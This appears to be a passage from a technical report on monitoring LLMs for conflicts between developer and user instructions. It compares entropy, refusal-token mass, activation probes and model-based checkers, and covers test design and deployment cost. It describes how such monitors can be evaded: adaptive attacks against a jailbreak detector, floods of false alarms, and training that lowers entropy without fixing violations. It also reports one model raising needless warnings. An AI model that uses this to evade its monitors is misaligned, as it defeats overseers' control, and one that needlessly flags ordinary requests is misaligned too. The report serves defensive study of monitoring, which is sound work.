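Most benchmarks run each task once and use the result as the task's label. If a state has $p = 0.75$, two runs agree with probability $0.75^2 + 0.25^2$, or 62.5%. Jia and colleagues found agreement between runs of 90% to 99% for the Qwen3 models, Nemotron and Llama-3.1-8B without reasoning, and 65% to 94% with reasoning for the models that support it.

| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | Two runs agree | Runs needed for a majority label that is right 90% of the time |
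|---|---|---|
| Office | 94% | 1 |
| Banking | 83% | 3 |
| Messaging | 77% | 7 |
| Travel | 68% | 11 |

Averages over many tasks are more stable, but they can still get the direction of a small effect wrong. Reasoning lowered the share of injections followed in travel tasks by 4.6 percentage points, but an experiment with one run per task would show an increase 14% of the time. Noisy labels also limit the score of any monitor that reads the state. The monitor for agent B had the exact value of every probability and still scored 0.94 instead of 1.

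### What carries over to developer-user conflicts

The mathematics applies directly, with the whole prompt, including the developer's and user's instructions, as the state and the side the model follows as the outcome. Entropy, refusal-token mass and activations at the last prompt token are the same for every run of a given prompt, so each has a within-state AUROC of 0.5. This limit doesn't apply to ELCD because it uses the finished reply.

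These numbers don't apply to conflicts between developers and users, and nobody appears to have published a read-time share, a within-state AUROC or a ceiling for those conflicts. The high scores for exposure may not transfer either, because a command is out of place in a bank record, while a request for plain prose is normal in a user message.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning affects these conflicts. Laddha and colleagues ran the same Qwen models with reasoning off and on, with the developer's instruction first in the system message. Reasoning raised the developer's share of wins by 1 to 13 points at four of five Qwen 3 sizes. It lowered the share at five of seven Qwen 3.5 sizes, but only two of those decreases held up on both halves of the scenarios. These average changes don't show how often identical prompts end differently. However, Laddha and colleagues sent most trials three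 times, so the replies they plan to release could provide a first estimate of the read-time share without new runs.

For a model that doesn't reason, the refund conflict may be close to the best case for an early monitor. If a brace always leads to JSON and "The" always leads to prose, the first-token probabilities are the chances of each outcome. A monitor that reads them would reach the read-time ceiling, although it couldn't predict which token the software would sample. If the model does reason, these probabilities are available only after the reasoning ends.

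The contrast between attack templates suggests that, with reasoning, more of the outcome could still be undecided after the model reads the prompt when both requests look legitimate, as in the refund example. Training on the instruction hierarchy could have the opposite effect by making the model follow the developer almost every time. McCauley and colleagues measured 98.3% compliance for GPT 5.4. At that rate the outcome varies little, and the read-time share would be of little help in catching the remaining failures. The measurement would be more informative on models that often follow the user instead, using prompts that keep the developer's rule fixed and vary only the user's request.

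## Confounds, controlled tests and deliberate manipulation

Prompts with conflicting instructions differ from ordinary prompts in other ways too, as do replies that violate an instruction from replies that comply. A detector that tracks one of these other differences may do well on a benchmark but fail on a developer's own traffic.

### Recognizing only the type of rule

Suppose a benchmark contains 100 conflicts over JSON and 100 over verb tense, and a detector can identify only which of the two rules a prompt contains.

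| Conflict | Violations | Compliant replies | Detector's prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 95 | 5 | Violation | 95 |
| Tense | 5 | 95 | Compliance | 95 |

The detector has an accuracy of 95%, an AUROC of 0.95 and an FPR95 of 5%. But it gives every JSON conflict the same score, so it can't separate the 5 compliant replies from the 95 violations. Within each conflict type, its AUROC is 0.5. A company whose only rule is about JSON would get an alarm for every conflict.

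Two common safeguards would not reveal the shortcut. Balancing the outcomes changes nothing, because the benchmark already has 100 violations and 100 compliant replies. Shuffling the labels before training would lower accuracy to about 50%, but it would do the same to a detector that did predict individual cases. A metadata baseline exposes the shortcut because it also reaches 95%. The 0.80 baseline that Balp-Straffon and colleagues found on Llama-3.1-8B is a milder case of the same problem.

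Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, give an extreme example from another field. They trained probes on Qwen3-14B to tell whether a question called for deduction, induction or abduction (choosing the best explanation), and took each kind of question from a different benchmark. The best probe was 100% accurate. They then used regression to remove the parts of the activations that could be predicted from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

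They conclude that format explains the entire separation, but their experiment can't distinguish the effect of format from that of reasoning. Each kind of reasoning came from exactly one benchmark, so removing the effect of the benchmark also removes any real trace of the reasoning. A test of instruction conflicts would have the same problem if every JSON conflict ended in a violation and every tense conflict in compliance, so a useful test needs conflict types that each produce both outcomes.

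### What else moves the signals

Post-training, which turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant, greatly lowers entropy. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this in Llama models using the "branching factor", the exponential of average entropy, which estimates how many next tokens are realistic options. Post-training divided the branching factor by 2 to 5 overall. At the start of the output, it sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2, which is a drop in entropy from 2.48 nats to 0.18. An even split between two instructions adds at most 0.693 nats at a single token, so a difference in training can easily change entropy more than a conflict does.

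Post-training also makes repeated samples more alike. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared stories beginning "Once upon a time" from base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and found that the instruction-tuned models' stories varied substantially less in content.

Entropy also depends on what the model is writing. In *Learning Where to Look* (2026), a model that examines images by selecting regions had a mean entropy of 0.522 on the coordinates of each region, 0.229 on its reasoning and 0.006 on its answers. An open-ended request, such as one for gift ideas, leaves the model many more choices than a request for a shop's postcode.

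The prompt and the position in the output also affect entropy. Yang, Li and Holtzman found that the branching factor usually falls as the output grows, and that a more informative prompt mostly changes its starting value and how fast it falls. The decline is a weak indicator of quality. On a set of competition maths problems, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found that entropy fell at similar rates in correct and incorrect solutions.

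Sampling settings change the measurements even when the model and prompt stay the same. The earlier refund example had logits of 3 for the brace, 2 for "The" and 0 for "Sorry". Sampling divides each logit by the temperature before applying the softmax.

| Temperature | Brace | "The" | "Sorry" | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% | 0.380 |
| 1 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% | 0.714 |
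| 2 | 54.7% | 33.2% | 12.2% | 0.953 |

Refusal-token mass rises 56-fold from the top row to the bottom. Some systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. If a system keeps only the smallest set of tokens that covers 90% of the probability, it drops "Sorry" at every temperature except the highest, and the refusal-token mass becomes zero. An operator can avoid both effects by computing the signals from the raw logits at a fixed temperature.

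Tokenization affects average entropy because most of the uncertainty about a word may fall on its first piece, leaving the remaining pieces nearly certain. If an even two-way choice gives the first piece of a four-piece word an entropy of 0.693 nats and the other three have almost none, the average is only about 0.173. A language whose words split into more pieces can therefore have a lower average even when the model is equally uncertain about which word comes next. For this reason, Alsamarneh and Alhussein scored each word by its most uncertain piece.

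The first word of a response can also be ambiguous. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, copied activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones to find which ones cause refusals. Some copies made the model start with "I'm" but continue with "happy" instead of "sorry". A list of refusal words that included "I'm" would count both responses as refusals.

Probes can detect how difficult a task is. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes at the end of the prompt to predict whether a model would succeed. On gpt-oss-20b with high reasoning effort, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64 and a small neural network reached 0.76. In the benchmark by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, one of the 41 conflicts is between an instruction to write normally and an instruction to begin sentences with successive letters of the alphabet. A probe could predict that the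 model won't follow the alphabet rule from the rule's difficulty alone, regardless of whether the developer or the user gave it.

Output length can change even when instructions don't conflict. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), simple constraints lowered the output scores of instruction-tuned models by 17.4% to 48.1%. The paper attributes this to the constraints blocking words that the models' usual templates depend on, so the models give minimal answers instead. The scores of base versions changed much less, and one improved by 7.1%. *LIFEBench* (2025) found that how well models follow length instructions varies with the type of task, the language and the length of the input.

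Models facing the same conflicts differ widely in how often they refuse or use hesitation wording. In the benchmark by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, where conflicts concern matters such as format and tone, Qwen2.5-7B refused in 0.1% of replies and Llama-3.1-8B in 6.9%. Refusal-token mass may therefore rise a little even when a conflict gives the model no obvious reason to refuse. Gemma-3-27B commented on the conflict in 34.3% of replies and Gemma-4-E4B in 15.2%, compared with 0.3% to 6.3% for the other six models. Commenting on the conflict didn't reliably lead Gemma-3-27B to follow the developer.

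In one of the 41 conflicts, one instruction is to answer directly and confidently, and the other is to hedge. Hesitant wording then shows which instruction the model followed, so a detector that counts it as a sign of doubt would be wrong.

### Length, with and without controls

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* that averaging entropy over a reply doesn't remove the effect of length. On translation, summarization and maths problems, the average entropy of Llama 3.1 8B fell as outputs became longer, which made longer outputs look more certain. The probability of the whole output made them look less certain, since every extra token lowers it.

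Their correction fits a line to the relation between entropy and length on a set of training outputs and subtracts the value the line predicts:

$$u_{\text{corrected}} = u - (\alpha L + \beta)$$

Here $u$ is the average entropy, $L$ is the length, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from the fit. Suppose the line predicts 0.25 nats for a 100-token reply and 0.10 for a 400-token one, and the measured values are 0.25 and 0.20. The short reply has the higher raw entropy, but subtracting the predictions leaves 0 for the short reply and 0.10 for the long one, so the long reply has unusually high entropy for its length.

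Subtracting the trend can also remove real information. Accuracy on the maths problems fell with length, so Vashurin and colleagues used quality labels to restore that part of the trend. If a developer wants fewer than 5 sentences and the user wants at least 10, the reply's length determines whether it is a violation, and a full correction for length would hide that.

The opposite error is to credit a signal with information that comes from length. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Golinski et al., 2025) proves that AUROC is systematically distorted when the score and the label share a bias such as length. In the sentence-count conflict, total entropy grows with every token, so it would predict violations by the user's side even if there were no uncertainty about which instruction to follow.

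In *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?* (2024), the study closest to the question of violations, Heo and colleagues tested whether uncertainty signals reveal that a reply has broken its instructions. They used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a script can check, and also built a version in which compliant and non-compliant replies have similar lengths.

| Signal and test | AUROC |
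|---|---|
| Average token entropy, IFEval | 0.44 to 0.50 |
| Probability of the whole reply, natural lengths | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Probability of the whole reply, matched lengths | 0.42 to 0.48 |
| Probe on activations, clear-cut cases | 0.72 to 0.79 |
| Probe on activations, subtle errors | 0.51 to 0.58 |

Entropy did no better than guessing. The reply's probability looked mildly useful until the researchers matched the lengths, which suggests that it had mostly been measuring length. The probes did clearly better but lost most of their advantage on subtle errors. The figures don't carry over directly, because the models are old and the prompts contain no conflict between a developer and a user. They still suggest caution about ELCD, because most of its familiar conflicts involve obvious differences, such as prose in place of JSON.

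*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, a newer study of more than 50 models, uses generated tasks that have exactly one correct long answer, so a program can check each small unit of the output. Confidence partly separated correct lines from incorrect ones, but it largely failed to do so for the smallest units, and a single forbidden word in a long reply is an error of that size.

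### A test that would settle the matter

A good test of whether a signal tracks the conflict starts with four versions of the refund prompt that have the same task and instructions of equal length in tokens.

| | User asks for JSON | User asks for prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer requires JSON** | Compatible | Conflict |
| **Developer requires prose** | Conflict | Compatible |

Each instruction appears in one conflicting prompt and one compatible prompt as the developer message, and likewise as the user message. A detector that adds a weight for each instruction would therefore get an AUROC of exactly 0.5, whatever the weights. To do better, it has to use the relationship between the two messages.

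A detector could still pick up on repetition instead of conflict, because the compatible prompts contain the same request twice and the conflicting prompts don't. The test therefore also needs compatible prompts with two different instructions, such as a developer request for JSON and a user request for short sentences.

The table already includes a role swap, and *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) shows why that matters. Models fine-tuned to obey only the privileged role had partly learned to obey certain kinds of task instead. One followed a user's grammar-checking request that contradicted the system message, because grammar checking resembled the privileged tasks in its training data. After the researchers added training examples with the roles' contents swapped, the success rate in resisting one set of hijacking attacks rose from 33% to 72%.

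Every prompt should have a second version that puts both instructions in the user's message, which keeps the contradiction but removes the difference in authority. If the detector's scores don't change, it is detecting contradictions in general, which may be enough for a monitor that can look up who wrote each instruction.

The test should also vary the wording. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes meant to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, wrapping identical tasks in 36 combinations of wording. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between the probe's score and model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending on the wording alone. Two directions built from the same wording had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings had only 0.375. More test items could raise the reliability of comparisons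 between models to at most 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while more wordings could raise it to 0.541. This suggests that a test of instruction conflicts would benefit more from ten ways of demanding JSON than from ten times as many questions about refunds.

The training data must leave out whole types of conflict so that the detector can be tested on them. A random split would put JSON conflicts in both training and test data, and the detector could succeed by recognizing them. *CG-Probes* (2026), on grading patients' questions to a medical assistant, splits its data by topic in a similar way. It pairs each question with a higher-grade question on the same topic and assigns each whole cluster of topics to training, validation or evaluation.

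Probes also need baselines. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to look for benchmark questions in a model's training data, requires both a shuffled-label control and a comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences. For predicting outcomes, that classifier would be the lookup table of usual winners suggested earlier, extended to cover wording. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a classifier that uses only short character sequences from the prompt. If either kind of classifier matches the probe, the activations may add no information beyond the text.

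Researchers should run each prompt several times to separate differences between prompts from random variation in sampling. In agent tests, they should also replay the same tool outputs in every run. Otherwise, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, variation between runs mixes the model's uncertainty with randomness in the environment.

Finally, the researchers should calculate AUROC for each type of conflict before averaging. With the 95 violations and 5 compliant replies in the JSON example, a detector with no predictive power would score from about 0.24 to 0.76 by chance. With 950 and 50, the range narrows to about 0.42 to 0.58. Types with a more even split of outcomes need far fewer cases for a range that narrow.

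The whole design is feasible. Forty types in four versions, with 5 wordings, 20 tasks and 8 runs each, need 128,000 replies, which is close to the size of Balp-Straffon and colleagues' benchmark. Including the copies with both instructions in one message doubles that number. Separate studies have done much of the work.

| Part of the test | Closest existing work | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Matched compatible prompts | Kale and Vishwanath's clean twins, for planted instructions | Two compatible instructions from a developer and a user |
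| Roles swapped | Balp-Straffon and colleagues; Ma and colleagues | – |
| Both instructions in one channel | Balp-Straffon and colleagues, for behaviour | Detector scores on these prompts |
| Conflict types held out | Balp-Straffon and colleagues, by category; Ma and colleagues, on three tasks | Matched compatible prompts for the held-out types |
| Metadata baseline | Balp-Straffon and colleagues | A lookup by conflict and order together |
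| Repeated runs | Jia and colleagues, for planted instructions | Developer-user conflicts |
| AUROC for each conflict type | None found | All of it |

The outcome probes did little or no better than guessing on held-out categories of conflict, which is the most discouraging result so far. A detector of whether a conflict is present could transfer better, and the four-way table would show whether it does.

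### A user who rewords requests

The tests above assume that nobody is trying to fool the detector, but even then a user's phrasing can change which instruction the model follows. In the benchmark by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, the two Llama models followed the developer at most 2% of the time when the user's message told them to disregard earlier instructions, while Gemma-4-31B followed the developer at a high rate with every wording. A more authoritative system message raised compliance by 27 percentage points on gpt-oss-20b but barely changed it on Llama-3.1-8B. A detection threshold chosen on politely worded conflicts may therefore be wrong for blunt ones.

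Evidence on deliberate manipulation comes from jailbreak detectors. Hu, Wang and colleagues first located the activations that cause a refusal, using pairs of prompts that differ in one harmful word. The activations with the strongest effect on refusal were in the middle layers, just after that word. The effect was weaker at the last token of the prompt, where most probes take their input.

Their detector, SALO (Sparse Activation Localization Operator), therefore reads a block of middle layers at every token of the prompt and keeps the strongest response to each learned pattern. They trained it on about 5,500 prompts after removing the ones marked as jailbreaks. They set the threshold to flag 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a collection in which many harmless requests resemble harmful ones. The table gives results on Qwen2.5-7B, and its two "refusal direction" rows use a difference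 of class means.

| Detector | AUROC on XSTest | Plain harmful requests caught | Machine-optimized attacks caught | Fluent attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction, last token | 0.930 | 50.4% | 0% | 61.2% |
| Refusal direction, average over tokens | 0.475 | 25.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear probe | 0.930 | 99.0% | 82.9% | 99.2% |
| SALO | 0.946 | 99.0% | 88.3% | 98.8% |

The last-token direction has almost the same AUROC as SALO on ordinary prompts, but it misses every machine-optimized attack. A high AUROC on ordinary prompts is therefore little evidence that a detector is robust to deliberate manipulation.

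The researchers then tested SALO against an automated attacker with full access to the model, the detector and its threshold. The attacker tried both to obtain harmful answers and to avoid detection.

| 70 harmful prompts, Qwen2.5-7B | Before adaptive pressure | Under adaptive pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts detected | 98.6% | 84.3% |
| Harmful answers obtained | 25.7% | 7.0% |
| Harmful answers obtained without detection | 1.4% | 1.4% |

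Missed prompts rose from 1 to 11, but most of the 11 no longer produced anything harmful, because the altered text had lost its original meaning. Hu, Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot suppress the signal without destroying the harmful request. That conclusion is too strong for a test of one model and one configuration of the attacker. With only 70 prompts, the 84.3% detection rate is also consistent with a true rate between about 74% and 91%. They also note that detectors based on gradients or hidden states often struggle against attacks designed to suppress their signals.

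SALO's resistance depends on the order of the text. Activations at each point reflect only the text so far, so nothing added after a harmful request can change the activations within it. Likewise, the user's message can't change the activations within the developer's message, which comes before it. But a conflict can't be detected until the user's message, where the user chooses every word.

SALO also works only when the model recognizes harm, and according to its paper, it can miss requests the model fails to understand. A request for plain prose contains no harm to recognize, so the 84.3% figure doesn't estimate how well a conflict detector would work. Nobody appears to have published a test of a conflict detector under adaptive pressure.

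### A user who provokes false alarms

A user can also disrupt a monitor by setting it off with harmless requests. The earlier probe caught 39 violations and raised 1,019 false alarms in 100,000 requests. If someone adds 1,000 harmless requests that all trigger it, the share of correct alarms falls from 3.7% to 1.9%. If reviewers still have time to check only 1,058 alarms and choose them at random, they would find about 20 of the 39 violations.

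None of the detector papers discussed here tests this kind of disruption, but their results on harmless prompts show where it might succeed. In the SALO comparison, the refusal direction averaged over all tokens caught every attack but only a quarter of plain harmful requests. On XSTest, it did slightly worse than guessing. It seems to respond more to the form of the attack prompts than to harm, so harmless text of a similar form might set it off. The prompt-entropy detector may have the same weakness, since its performance collapsed on harmless look-alikes.

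Token entropy is more directly vulnerable, because inserting unexpected text can raise it without any conflict between instructions. Yang, Li and Holtzman raised the branching factor this way partway through an output. ELCD's training data includes empty user messages, so its score could depend on whether the user gave an instruction at all. If it does, an ordinary request for short sentences could raise the score.

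### Training that rewards calm-looking outputs

The third kind of manipulation can happen without a hostile user. A developer may train a model to sound more confident, or reward it for low entropy, and so change the signal without fixing the behaviour.

Suppose a model violates the developer's instruction by following the user's in 60% of runs of the refund conflict. A reward for low entropy tends to strengthen whichever answer is already more likely, so training might raise this rate to 99%. The entropy of the choice would then fall from 0.673 to 0.056 nats, and an operator who watched only entropy would think the model had improved.

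*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes several existing training methods that derive rewards from a model's own uncertainty, and warns that a more probable output isn't necessarily correct. Whether these rewards help depends on which answer the model already favours. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, using entropy as a reward made models safer because they already favoured refusing most harmful requests. In conflicts over format, Llama-3.1-8B usually favours the user's instruction.

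Training can also make entropy more informative. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) trained models to abstain when a question lacks information they need. On such questions, their average entropy was higher than that of both the original model and one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. In a geometry example, the increase occurred mainly on tokens about the missing details. A developer could similarly try rewarding a model for noticing instruction conflicts, though the operator would then have to recalibrate the monitor's threshold.

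Ordinary training puts less direct pressure on activations because it rewards the model's text. Activations still change with the model's weights, so a probe fitted before training may no longer work afterwards. If the developer uses the probe's score as a reward, training can lower the score without reducing violations, as it can with entropy.

### Which signals are most exposed

The table compares the signals under all three kinds of pressure. Apart from the SALO results, its entries are mostly inferences from how each signal works.

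| Signal | Exposure to the user's wording | Exposure to training | Inside access needed to target it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output length | High, since the user can request a length | High | None |
| Hesitation wording | High, since the user can request a tone | High | None |
| Token entropy | High, since open-ended or unusual requests change it | High, and some methods reward it directly | None to disturb it; token probabilities to aim at a threshold |
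| Refusal-token mass | Moderate, since it depends on what the user asks for | High, since training creates the refusal templates | None to disturb it; token probabilities to aim at a threshold |
| Probe on the prompt | Moderate to high, since it reads the user's words | Indirect, unless the probe's score is the reward | Weights and probe for a precise attack |
| Hidden states of the reply | Indirect, through the reply | Indirect, unless the detector's score is the reward | Weights and detector for a precise attack |

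Probes and hidden-state detectors are the hardest for an outsider to target precisely, but open weights reduce this advantage. A developer can usually read activations only in an open-weight model, which anyone else can also download, so the developer can keep only the trained detector and its threshold private.

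## Cost, access, false alarms and simpler alternatives

An operator can only use signals that the serving software exposes, and a monitor that runs on every reply has to use little compute. The table lists what each signal needs and includes two methods that use only text.

| Method | Extra computation | What the operator must be able to read |
|---|---|---|
| Output length | None | The reply or its token count |
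| Hesitation wording | A text search | The reply, and the reasoning if available |
| Token entropy | One sum over the vocabulary per token | The whole token distribution |
| Refusal-token mass | One short sum at the start of the answer | The probabilities of the listed tokens |
| Linear probe | One vector product | Activations |
| ELCD | One pass over the finished conversation, then a small network | Activations |
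| Grouping 30 sampled answers | 29 more full runs | Replies |
| Asking a model to check | One or more model calls | The conversation |

Probes and ELCD need activations, so they can be used only on open-weight models or by the companies that serve closed ones. The data available through a closed model's API varies by provider and model, and can change. Candogan and colleagues could get only the five largest probabilities at each position from OpenAI's models. Kariyappa and Suh could read Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning and sort the model's failures by cause, but they did not diagnose GPT-5.3's reasoning.

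The top five token probabilities are not enough to compute entropy accurately. Suppose they add up to 90%, the smallest is 2%, and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The missing 10% could be split among five more tokens at 2% each, which adds 0.39 nats, or spread evenly over all the others, which adds 1.38. The difference is larger than the 0.693 nats that an even split between two instructions would contribute. Refusal-token mass is also hard to measure, because a token with a probability of 0.1% will rarely be in the top five.

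A probe adds almost no computation. On Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe takes 4,096 multiplications per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for the model. The delay can still be noticeable, as Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) found in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Their probe, ICP, has about 350,000 weights and monitors Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI. The server held back each token until the probe had scored it, as live blocking requires. With 64 users on four GPUs, total output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own GPU cut the loss to 0.6%, but output per GPU fell by about a fifth because the system used five GPUs instead of four.

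### From error rates to alarms

In this example, 10,000 conversations include 100 violations, and a detector catches 95 of them at a given threshold. The first two rows of the table use the false-alarm rates Ma and colleagues report for ELCD on Mistral-7B, first for familiar conflicts and then for unseen ones. The third row uses the false-alarm rate at which half of the alarms would be correct.

| False-alarm rate | Violations caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
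|---|---|---|---|
| 2.67% | 95 | 264 | 26% |
| 16.59% | 95 | 1,642 | 5% |
| 0.96% | 95 | 95 | 50% |

The more reliably a model follows the developer, the smaller the share of alarms that are correct. If 100 of the 10,000 conversations contain a conflict and the model follows the developer in 98.3% of those, as GPT 5.4 did in McCauley and colleagues' tests, there are fewer than two violations. The detector with the 2.67% false-alarm rate would still raise 267 false alarms, and about 1 alarm in 170 would be correct.

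These calculations also assume that the false-alarm rate stays the same on real traffic. Alfano and colleagues set ICP's threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in their validation data, then kept it fixed.

| Harmless conversations | Flagged by ICP |
|---|---|
| Coding sessions from real users | 0.56% |
| Simulated agent tasks | 2.48% |
| Deployment data | 6.93% |
| Agent tasks from Gray Swan, a red-teaming company | 19.30% |

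In 9,900 harmless conversations, the lowest rate would produce 55 false alarms and the highest 1,911, though the Gray Swan figure is imprecise because it comes from few conversations. Developers therefore have to measure the rate on their own traffic before choosing a threshold.

The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per passage or per conversation. ICP flagged 0.80% of the passages in entirely harmless conversations but 5.44% of the conversations themselves, because each passage is another chance for a false alarm. ELCD scores one reply at a time, so its false-alarm rate per conversation would rise with the number of replies.

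### A cheap filter before a costly check

A detector with many false alarms can still save money if it only decides which replies get a closer look. Suppose a language model reviews replies at 1 cent each, catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of other replies. In the table, the detector is assumed to be free, to have ELCD's error rates and to make mistakes independently of the reviewer.

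| Arrangement | Replies reviewed | Cost (dollars) | Violations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reads everything | 10,000 | 100.00 | 95 | 99 |
| Filter with 16.59% false alarms, then reviewer | 1,737 | 17.37 | 90 | 16 |
| Filter with 2.67% false alarms, then reviewer | 359 | 3.59 | 90 | 3 |

Even the poor filter cuts the cost by 83% and loses only five violations. The drop in false alarms is less certain, because as many as 99 could remain if the filter and the reviewer wrongly flag the same harmless replies.

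The savings disappear if the filter can't detect violations of the developer's kind of rule. The outcome probes that Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained did little better than guessing on categories of conflict left out of their training. A filter that picked replies at random would still send the reviewer 1,737 of them, but these would contain only about 17 of the 100 violations, and the reviewer would never see the other 83 or so.

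In general, if the filter costs $c_1$ per reply, the reviewer costs $c_2$, and the filter passes on a share $q$ of the replies, the average cost is

$$c = c_1 + q\,c_2$$

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system of this kind. In one version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The formula gives 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the reported share. Replacing the first classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute would therefore remove most of the remaining compute.

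### Probes in deployed systems

A probe has to improve on Anthropic's earlier system, the separate text classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and 0.38 percentage points to its refusal rate. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues later found that linear probes, which require almost no extra computation, performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size.

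The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* screens exchanges with a linear probe, then checks the flagged ones with a probe and a separate classifier combined. It cost an eighth as much as the two-stage version without probes. In a trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Testers spent over 1,700 hours trying to get it to allow answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None found a method that got all eight answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

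Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared probes with language models that read the request. In their overall error rate, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

| Detector | Overall error | Missed attacks in very long prompts | Missed attacks disguised as stories |
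|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 6.18% | 99.13% | 47.56% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 2.64% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6.06% | 20.65% |

The chosen probe performed almost as well as Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using Flash only for the 8% of requests on which the probe was least certain gave a lower error than using either alone, though the error bars are wide. The linear probe failed on long prompts because averaging over hundreds of thousands of tokens hides a short harmful request. The chosen probe instead takes the highest score from any ten-token window. A monitor for instruction conflicts would need a similar method, because a one-line request for prose can come at the end of a very long conversation.

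Reflection AI's ICP also detects cyber misuse. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3 reading the text, but the two detected harmful conversations at similar rates (94.1% and 92.6%). On isolated requests, the text monitors did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates. The probe's clearest advantages are therefore its cost and its ability to locate the harmful part of a long conversation.

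Deployed probes are used to detect misalignment as well as misuse. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's internal traffic. Activation probes are the first layer, followed by a model that reviews the flagged behaviour, then by AI investigators, and then by people.

None of these probes checks whether a user's request contradicts a developer's instruction. They should need little compute for that task too, but they may be less accurate. A ban on weapons help is the same for every customer, so a company can train one probe on a huge dataset. Alfano and colleagues used over a million labelled passages. Developers' rules differ between products, so a general conflict probe would have to infer the rule from each system message, while ICP enforces one fixed policy. Alfano and colleagues suggest, as future work, probes that users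 can direct with a prompt.

### Asking the model to check for a conflict

The most direct alternative is to ask a language model whether the latest message conflicts with an earlier instruction, because the model can read a new rule without retraining. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh studied why models fail, then tested two such monitors.

The researchers took conflicts from IHEval, put the developer's instruction first and the conflicting request last, and inserted zero, four or eight harmless chat turns between them. Each of the three conversation lengths had 541 conflicts over rules such as word counts and 1,860 over safety, such as requests to reveal a secret code. A script graded each reply. For each failure, a language model used the reasoning behind the reply to find the first step that went wrong. The steps were finding the instructions (identification),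 settling the conflict (resolution) and carrying out the decision in the reply (realization).

The most common failure depended on the model and the task. On formatting and wording rules, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's failures shifted from mostly resolution to mostly identification as conversations got longer. On safety conflicts, Qwen's failures stayed mainly at resolution, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's were mainly at realization. A monitor that checks only the prompt can't detect a realization failure.

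The first monitor checks the input. While the model starts its answer, a second copy of the model checks whether the latest message conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction. If it does, the software discards the draft, adds a warning to the conversation and starts again. The second monitor runs once the draft is finished. It prompts the model to check whether the draft breaks a higher-ranked instruction and, if so, to rewrite it. Because this monitor checks the output, it can catch all three kinds of failure.

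The output monitor reduced violations of the formatting and wording rules by 81% to 99% across Gemma-4-31B-IT, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. Adding a fixed reminder to follow the hierarchy after the user's message, without any detection, reduced them sharply too, though less than the monitors did. On safety conflicts, the reminder sometimes made Claude Sonnet 4.6 perform worse. Developers should test the reminder before building a detector because it costs almost nothing.

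Kariyappa and Suh also measured how often the monitors raised alarms on compatible instructions. The next table applies the input monitor's rates on formatting and wording rules to 10,000 conversations, 100 of which contain a conflict. An alarm counts as correct if the instructions conflict, whether or not the model would have broken the rule.

| Model | Conflicts caught | Needless warnings in testing | False alarms in 9,900 conversations | Share of alarms that are correct |
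|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 99.6% | 0.2% | 18 | 84% |
| GPT-5.3 | 99.4% | 2.4% | 238 | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.2% | 12.2% | 1,208 | 8% |

Gemma's rate comes from a single needless warning in 541 tests, so the true rate could be as high as about 1%, or about 100 false alarms. The test also didn't count warnings that a judge considered defensible. The needless warnings from Claude Sonnet 4.6 show that asking a capable model doesn't guarantee few false alarms.

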